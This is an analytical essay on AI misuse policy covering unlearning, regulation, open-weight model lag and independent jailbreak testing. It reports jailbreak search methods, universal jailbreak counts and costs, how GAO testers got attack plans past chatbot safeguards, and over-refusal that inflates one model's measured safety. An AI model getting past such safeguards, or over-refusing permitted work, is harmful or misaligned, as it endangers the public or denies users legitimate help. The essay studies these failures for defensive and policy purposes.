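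A developer could remove hacking manuals and accounts of past break-ins from the training data. This might make a model worse at turning a flaw into a working attack, but it could still read code closely, and few people would pay for a programming assistant that couldn't. The most dangerous results are flaws nobody knew about, which aren't in the training data anyway. When Mythos 5 finds one, it has worked it out from the code.

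Two experiments seem to suggest otherwise. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes an unlearning method that greatly reduced a model's score on multiple-choice questions about offensive cybersecurity, with little effect on harmless computing questions. GRAM's cybersecurity compartment also worked about as well as filtering. But the first experiment tested factual knowledge, and GRAM's tested how well the model predicted cybersecurity text. A model could do badly on both tests and still detect that a program never checks a password. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

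### Looking it up or working it out

A model can use information it never learned in training if it can read it while answering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, and their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking largely prevented models from using the abstracts this way, so it complements filtering despite being easy to reverse. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, likewise names online search as a limit on what changes to training can guarantee.

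O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone whose model can find a dangerous paper could find it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a weak model that only repeats the paper's contents. A stronger model could explain the paper to a novice, combine it with other papers and help when an experiment fails, the sort of help developers worry about most.

Developers of closed models have an advantage here because they control the tools. They could keep dangerous papers out of their own search results or, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, open databases of dual-use knowledge only to trusted users. A determined user could still paste in a paper from elsewhere, but a classifier could then check that text in the conversation. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model that has to work through an unfamiliar subject step by step gives monitors more to examine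 than one that can recall the answer. So even imperfect removal may be a useful layer of defense, because a user making a disguised request has to supply the missing knowledge.

As models become more capable, they may need less help to make up for the missing knowledge. In the studies of filtering and compartments, removal weakened larger models more, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. But Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Public safety depends on the absolute level, because a model that is far worse at virology than it might have been can still be good enough to help someone do harm.

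Rathi and Radford also worry that the trend could reverse in larger models if very capable ones can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a few in the prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter correctly passed as harmless. A reader's question on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the same problem for models that can work out missing knowledge for themselves. O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He was writing about open-weight models, but his reasoning also applies to closed ones.

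### Proving that a capability is absent

When testers fail to find an ability, the model may lack it or the testers may not have been good enough. How much the failure should reassure anyone depends on how likely the test was to succeed. Suppose an inspector starts with a probability *p* that the model has the ability, and the test would reveal it with probability *s* if it were there. After a test that finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability is

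$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

If the inspector initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and the test would catch it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 5%. If the test would catch it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 41%.

Usually nobody knows *s*. O'Brien and colleagues say that attacks like theirs can give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that other methods could probably elicit more. Badly designed questions can instead overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, which a model could do without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

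The best check is to compare the filtered model with an unfiltered twin, a model with the same design and amount of training but unfiltered data. If testers can draw the ability out of the twin but not out of the filtered model, the test works and the filter probably did too. Chen and colleagues had such a twin, but it barely beat guessing, so a low score from the filtered model was little evidence that the filter had worked. For a leading model, a twin would normally require a second enormous training run. A model with removable compartments would not need a separate twin, because the developer could test it with the compartment on and then off.

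O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that surviving many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. This could support a safety case based on inability, but a convincing one would need more than tampering tests:

- a record of what the developer removed, how it chose the material and how often the filter made mistakes;
- tests on complete tasks, by experts who can draw the ability out of the twin;
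- retraining on unrelated text that brings nothing back, and retraining on relevant text that works no faster than teaching the subject from scratch;
- the same tests with search and other tools available and relevant documents within reach;
- new tests after any further training or major improvement in the tools around the model.

No public study meets that standard for a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones. These are the largest models in the main studies, and what happened when researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge.

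| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Subject removed | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Resisted for up to 305 million tokens |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology | Larger models recovered less |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (protein model) | Viral proteins | Recovered for about $80 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Took 13 times as much text as after unlearning |
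| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Recovered after 2.09 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Recovered after 92 million tokens |

The token counts aren't comparable because the studies removed different subjects and defined recovery differently. Some attackers may also have tried harder. Glarou and Jaggi let their attackers use whichever training settings worked fastest, and ordinary filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens.

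None of the language models in these studies was dangerous to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. The studies show that researchers can keep related, harmless knowledge out of small models, but nobody has publicly shown that they can keep a hazardous capability out of a model that would otherwise have had it.

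### What a regulator could demand

A regulator could much more easily require developers to filter training data than require that a model contain no dangerous knowledge, because an inspector can check whether a developer followed a filtering procedure. Filtering is also inexpensive, and some developers say they already do it. Deciding what to remove would be harder. O'Brien and colleagues warn that any attempt to define unacceptable behaviour precisely tends to leave grey areas that people can exploit, and attackers could use a detailed public list of dangerous documents to find those documents.

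A law that required or rewarded the absence of dangerous knowledge would depend on tests that don't yet exist for large models. It would also have to treat existing models differently from new ones, because unlearning is unreliable and the alternative is retraining them from scratch. In cybersecurity, a strict version could effectively ban the best programming models.

In his July proposal, Amodei calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, without prescribing a design. He mentions modular training only as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Under such a rule, a developer could offer the removal of dangerous knowledge as evidence of safety, and the regulator could decide how much weight to give it.

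A regulator might eventually ask that the public version of a model lack its virology compartment, while vetted laboratories get the complete model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, but in this arrangement the public version would lack the knowledge itself. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it isn't sure it ever will.

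## The view that rules should target misuse and not the model

Filtering training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests and adding classifiers are attempts to make a model, or the service around it, safe before anyone uses it. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this can't work for most kinds of misuse. They compare the attempt to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

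Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about misuse that doesn't need a jailbreak because the request looks harmless. Their objection would therefore stand even if nobody ever found another jailbreak.

### What the request leaves out

A phishing email urges someone to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Someone planning a biological attack would likewise ask mostly about ordinary bioengineering. A propagandist could ask a completely accurate model for summaries of real news stories, then add the misleading context himself.

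Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They withdrew another example, intimate images made without consent, after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nude images, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that tradeoff is worthwhile.

That concession weakens their case in biology. Few people need advanced virology, whereas almost everyone needs emails, so a developer that can't tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist can refuse both. Anthropic did roughly this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. This approach is crude and hinders legitimate researchers, but it may still work. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or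 setting around it.

The argument also applies less to a closed service than to a model on its own, because identity checks and monitoring give the provider some of the context the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and consider monitoring a far easier technical problem than making the model itself safe. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

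The two returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they oppose restricting which models companies can release. They consider a government measure more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it comes before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal policymaking process. The June order against Fable 5 arguably did all three.

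### Defences that work whichever model the attacker used

Narayanan and Kapoor want to defend the places where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

The most direct way to target misuse is to prosecute it. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. The first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. A court can examine someone's intentions in a way that a classifier can't. But prosecution usually comes after the attack, and it is unlikely to deter a hostile government or someone who expects to die. It also requires finding the attacker. A closed developer's logs might help, but no such logs exist if the attacker ran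 an open-weight model at home.

In biology, the main proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. An attacker with perfect instructions still needs the material, so screening helps whether the instructions came from a jailbroken model or a textbook. It wouldn't stop someone who took a pathogen from nature or a laboratory freezer. Kapoor and Narayanan also propose tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts use AI to try to get past the checks. Biosecurity has some support from both parties in Congress, where Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in February 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

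The best evidence that defenders can benefit from the same abilities as attackers comes from software. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity and shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users. In April 2026, with access to Mythos Preview, a restricted forerunner of Mythos 5, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* notes that Mozilla had fixed about 420 over the previous 14 months.

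But a published fix also shows attackers what was broken, and users stay exposed until they install it. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built eight working exploits from them. An open-weight model can now do similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, attacked six Firefox releases using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. Finding and writing fixes faster is therefore of limited use unless users also get them faster. In September, the software developer jyn wrote in *a year to fix security* that deploying the fixes was the hard part that remained.

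Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic because defenders have faced a similar situation before. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The two concede that the early internet was so insecure that 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. The comparison also has a weakness, because older tools mostly found flaws and left people to turn them into attacks, while models like Mythos do both.

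### Whether attackers can go elsewhere

The case against regulating closed models depends heavily on attackers having somewhere else to go, as Anthropic argued they did after the Amazon report.

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested one alternative, the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every plainly worded harmful request about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each of three simple jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. The jailbreaks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time. Someone had posted the quickest on social media for the model's predecessor, and it worked unchanged. The jailbreak tax was also small, because the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

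FAR.AI describes these as attacks by low-skill attackers. That is fair for the copied jailbreak, but professional red-teamers ran the tests, and an amateur might have needed longer to develop the other two. The researchers also reached the model through DeepSeek's own service rather than by downloading the weights, which would have made a jailbreak unnecessary. DeepSeek could have blocked a jailbreak that was already public, so the result partly reflects how little the company did to protect its service.

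Other open-weight models resist jailbreaks little better. The safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. Some closed models are also easy to jailbreak, since the cost of breaking the leading ones varies more than a hundredfold.

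Attackers can switch from closed models to open-weight ones, and some apparently do. But open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed models, so this argument for targeting misuse is strong for abilities that have already spread and weak for the newest ones.

### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates. The table includes estimates from CAISI (2026), Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine learning writer Raschka (2026). The cyber figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and its December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by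 Epoch's Barry.

| Estimate | Field | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
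| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release to the open weights |

The choice of tests accounts for some of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance, kept some private, and found a gap four times as large. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. In August, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two months later, Epoch's broader cyber index put GLM-5.3 more than half a year behind.

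A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. In July, British and American testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-writing tasks, and it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. But by November, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public, and it matched Mythos 5, one of the two models the US government had taken offline in June, on three of the UK institute's simulated networks. About five months after Mythos 5 was released, anyone could download a model that equaled it, on those tests at least.

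Estimates for biology are much rougher. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the nonprofit SaferAI had found GLM-5.2 a few months behind in biology and cybersecurity. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described retraining the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in the same two fields. The retrained model still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3. Neither result gives a reliable number of months, and the UK institute warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

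### What the delay buys

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that no one can keep a fixed level of ability restricted for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once someone has reached it. Work that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner calls the period before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". A government that tried to stop the spread would have to watch ever more people and machines, with less and less success.

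Suppose, then, that a closed model's safeguards hold back most attackers until an equally capable open-weight model comes out *L* months later. Defenders can use the closed model in the meantime, and they remove half of the remaining weaknesses every *d* months. If the damage attackers do each month is proportional to the weaknesses that remain, and a fraction *q* of attackers get past the safeguards anyway, the safeguards prevent this share of the total damage:

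$$V=(1-q)\left(1-2^{-L/d}\right)$$

The table assumes perfect safeguards, so *q* is zero. The defenders' speeds are illustrative, and the delays cover roughly the range of published lags.

| Time defenders take to halve the weaknesses | 3-month delay | 5-month delay | 8-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 65% | 82% | 94% |
| 5 months | 34% | 50% | 67% |
| 20 months | 10% | 16% | 24% |

Within this range, the defenders' speed matters more than the exact lag, and it can matter more than the quality of the safeguards. With a five-month delay, safeguards that stop only half of attackers would prevent 41% of the damage if defenders are fast, while perfect safeguards would prevent 16% if defenders are slow. Real defenders probably work faster once attacks begin, which would reduce the value of the delay.

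A developer of open-weight models can also create a buffer, but the only example so far lasted two weeks, when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it tested the model with vetted security partners. If defenders halve the weaknesses every five months, a two-week delay would prevent about 6% of the damage. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the lasting limits that OpenAI and Anthropic place on access to their strongest hacking models.

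Toner would use the buffer to help infrastructure operators prepare, build new AI abilities into defensive software, and plan for recovery from a large attack. For biology, Toner's list includes broad-spectrum antivirals, protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Toner claims no expertise in either field and offers these only as a sketch, but they would still be a lot of work for defenders to fit into a few months.

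GLM-5.3's release was an early test of what happens when strong hacking abilities spread. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, then followed. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now "nervous about it".

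The episode is weak evidence. A disclosure means someone found and reported a flaw, so a rush of them may show defenders doing their job. GLM-5.3 may also not have reached Mythos Preview's level. If Epoch is right that it was six to seven months behind, it matched closed models from before Mythos Preview was announced. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test, but its weights have been public only since November.

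### Harms that can't wait for better defences

In the calculation, damage builds up month by month while defenders catch up. But a single attack could do most of the damage if it started a pandemic. Vaccines and disease monitoring take years to build, so biological defences might hardly improve during a delay of a few months. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together, and writes of that case, "I don't particularly like our chances."

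Delay has some value even if defenders do nothing with the extra time. Suppose free access to a very dangerous model would create a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills millions. Delaying that access by five months would avoid about a 0.4% chance of such an attack, which would justify a lot of spending on safeguards.

Many defenders are also slow. Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as at real risk. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because one organisation can write a fix and send it to nearly everyone. A hospital may depend on old equipment and have nobody free to update it.

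The main problem for this view is that governments have done little of the work it requires. Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". They explain that resilience needs money and cooperation from many institutions, while the executive branch can restrict an AI company by itself. The costs of resilience also fall on society rather than on AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of these costs, but wrote in 2024 that the law had no way to make them do so. A government that relaxed its rules for models now would be relying on defences that mostly don't exist yet.

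But few of these writers would give up safeguards altogether. Toner favours limited efforts to delay the spread of new abilities, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a "crucial complement" to measures that change what models can do. These writers mainly disagree with the other camps about how long restrictions can work and how much else governments should do.

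All this is consistent with making safeguards strictest for abilities that no open-weight model has, and relaxing them as those models catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably weakened the case for blocking cyber work at Mythos 5's level, at least on the kinds of task the UK institute tested. It doesn't justify relaxing safeguards on any abilities Mythos 5.2 has beyond that level, or on biology, where how far open-weight models lag is still largely a guess.

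## How hard current models are to break in independent tests

The four views differ first on whether jailbreak resistance is rising fast enough to matter. Developers' own red-teaming can't settle this, because developers choose the attacks and decide which results to publish.

Independent tests so far suggest that a few developers have made their best models much harder to break, especially on biology, while others have done far less. But experts have still broken some of the better-defended models within a working day.

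### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, and by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had examined. In its best-known result, finding a jailbreak took ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute doesn't name the systems. A publicly known weakness was enough to break the first, but an expert had to invent a new method to break the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

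This is progress, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. They may come from different developers, and the ten-minute figure is low partly because one company had not fixed a known weakness. If resistance grew fortyfold every six months, the next system would have taken nearly 300 hours to break.

Progress also depends on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies put the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute says such gaps arise because some classifiers cover only one kind of misuse, and because developers can more easily block subjects that few people have a harmless reason to ask about. In some cases, the model answered the institute's testers without a jailbreak.

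The institute's 2026 results on OpenAI's models concern cyberattacks. Its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks the model carried out over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

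GPT-5.6 Sol, the next model, didn't do obviously better. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to OpenAI's system card as relayed in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent. The jailbroken model could still do long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without any loss of skill. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the institute reported.

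The news site Forkast complained of a double standard because Sol went on general sale even though its jailbreaks were potentially more severe than the one that took Fable 5 offline. The complaint has some merit, since a universal jailbreak for long cyber tasks sounds much worse than what Amazon's researchers found. But the institute reported Sol's weaknesses before the launch, so OpenAI had a chance to fix them, whereas Fable 5 was already on sale.

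Fable 5 may be the first exception to the UK AI Security Institute's record. Anthropic said in June that the institute was among the testers who failed to find a universal jailbreak before the launch, but did not specify how many hours the institute spent. The institute's December 2025 statement predates that test. In February 2026, the institute also reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may become a less useful measure of resistance.

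### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI tries to measure jailbreak resistance in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks against the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026. They collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer built another 500 from the same collection, choosing combinations that tend to work.

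The team wrote 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested the attacks in stages. Each attack was first tried on eight requests per field. Those that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72 requests in the field. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

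Automated graders checked whether each answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful detail. On 600 answers that people also labelled, the graders counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so the published counts are more likely too low than too high.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks yielded 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning that 77% and 46% of them, respectively, worked in at least one field. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

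FAR.AI's headline prices are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, or about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten versions of the same trick are one weakness. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate that discounts near-duplicates and assumes an attacker who tries candidates one at a time, screens each on a few requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success.

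By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found nothing for either model.

The order of the models stayed the same each time the team changed its assumptions, but the order of the fields sometimes changed. By the simple average, cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest field to break, at $24 according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. By the second estimate, it is the most expensive. The prices are therefore good evidence that one model is much weaker than another, but they don't reliably show which field a model is weakest in.

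They also leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, which the hypothetical attacker is assumed to have already. Someone starting from scratch would pay more, unless they got a working jailbreak from a friend or a forum, in which case they would pay nothing for the search.

Even the weaker models were better protected in biology. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in that field for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that an attack costing $58 drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but the full results don't show that this attack was a universal jailbreak in every field.

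### What a failed search can establish

FAR.AI couldn't divide its costs by zero for Fable 5 and Sol, so it calculated a lower bound instead. Suppose a fraction *p* of all the attacks one could assemble from the collection would work. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.003$$

If more than about three attacks in a thousand worked, a search of this size would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. At lower success rates, an attacker choosing at random would need to try more than 330 candidates on average. Timm and colleagues multiplied that number by the cost of testing each candidate to get a lower bound of about $14,200 on the average cost of finding a working attack.

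FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. Strictly, this is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. The bound also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. It is the same for Fable 5, Sol and the biology safeguards of the two weaker models, so it doesn't show which is hardest to break. Twice as many failed attempts would have roughly doubled the bound, even if the models were no safer. The true cost for Fable 5 could be $15,000 or many millions of dollars.

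More importantly, the bound covers only attacks like those in the collection. FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, which use the model's answers to improve the next attempt, because running them against every model and request would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can work particularly well on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Excluding them is a large omission, since a serious attacker who fails would presumably change something and try again. The tests also covered only ordinary conversation, not long tasks in which a model uses tools.

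FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreak, although the UK institute had earlier found one in six hours. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the institute's attack, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, it would be rash to treat a clean result from FAR.AI as evidence that experts would fail.

### A minimum standard

A test of common attacks is much better at identifying negligence than at showing that a model is safe. FAR.AI has turned its collection of attacks into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds can reliably get operational help in the five fields. FAR.AI calls the standard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", but a model that fails it has a weakness that competitors have already learned to fix.

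The standard doesn't require any particular design, but FAR.AI recommends several defences that leading developers already use:

- monitoring a model's reasoning before it answers, and its internal activity while it does;
- separate filters on requests and answers, which take the whole conversation into account;
- training the model so that users can't override the developer's instructions;
- testing combinations of known attacks, because a model may resist each of them separately.

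FAR.AI suggests that governments could use the standard when buying AI services, or to decide which models need closer testing. It would work well for choosing which models to test further, because the tests are cheap and a failure is easy to interpret. But the standard doesn't limit how many harmless requests a model may block, so a model that refused everything would pass. Developers could also train against the known techniques and leave similar weaknesses open. FAR.AI intends to keep updating the standard, which would help with this kind of training but not with excessive refusals.

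### One attack plan from each chatbot

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, covertly tested whether its staff could get a workable attack plan from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 16 October 2026 and was released a month later. According to the report, two of the chatbots gave information for building and detonating a bomb intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two gave information for attacking the electrical grid. All four suggested specific targets and methods, and each produced its plan in less than 12 hours.

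In every case, GAO's prompts triggered safeguards such as refusals, the removal of information or account suspensions, but GAO got past them with common techniques. The testers still finished within half a day, which is discouraging because supporters of layered safeguards count on bans to slow attackers down. The developers might have caught a real attacker afterwards, but the attacker would already have had the plan.

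GAO says it used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to confirm that the plans were viable, which makes its result stronger evidence of harmful output than an automated grader's score. It found that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots could assemble it in hours rather than weeks or months. That estimate matters a lot for judging the danger, but the tests had no comparison group of people trying to write the same plans with a search engine.

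The results can't be used to rank the companies. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO assigned the platforms to the two scenarios at random and gave each a letter from A to D. One plan per platform also doesn't show how often such an attempt would succeed. The tests predate the release of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

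### Thousands of requests on broader subjects

A much larger test produced an awkward result for Anthropic. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an uncensored open-weight model as the attacker, with no human expert involved. All three models were tested on 7,826 harmful requests under two kinds of attack, one that adapted to the model's replies and one that made a single persuasive attempt. An answer counted as a jailbreak if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified it as harmful.

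Opus 4.8 gave way in 5.76% of attempts and Fable 5 in 2.72%. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst at 8.19%.

The ten request categories are far broader than FAR.AI's five fields. They include hate speech, fraud, copyright infringement and bad medical advice, and none is dedicated to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Fable 5.1's worst result was on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. In cybersecurity, attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. No attack on exploit development succeeded against either Fable model. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were therefore in areas that matter to the public but have little to do with the mass harms behind the June order.

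The adaptive attack succeeded on 5.02% of requests to Fable 5, and the single persuasive attempt succeeded on 0.42%. But Fable 5 returned an answer to only 56% of all prompts, while Opus 4.8 did so for 91%. Among the prompts that got an answer, the adaptive attack worked about equally often on both models, at roughly 10%. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes from declining to engage.

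That is a fair point about the model, but the lower figure is the relevant one for judging protection because an attacker gets nothing from an empty reply. It is harder to know how many harmless requests Fable 5 also leaves unanswered, which can't be measured with a set of only harmful requests.

The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less reliable than the one between the two older models because Franco used a newer attacker model for it. Franco accepts that this leaves the size of the decline uncertain. The judges also disagreed, with one confirming only 20% of the suspected jailbreaks and another 66.5%. Fable 5 had the lowest jailbreak rate regardless of how many judges had to agree, but Fable 5.1 had a higher rate than Opus 4.8 only when at least three had to agree.

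Franco also ran fixed disguises, which don't adapt to the model's replies, against the two older models. Out of nearly 47,000 attempts on each, 80 worked on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. This agrees well with FAR.AI's finding that the best models withstand common fixed attacks. Most of Franco's successful attacks were adaptive, a kind FAR.AI did not test.

### A benchmark for open-weight models

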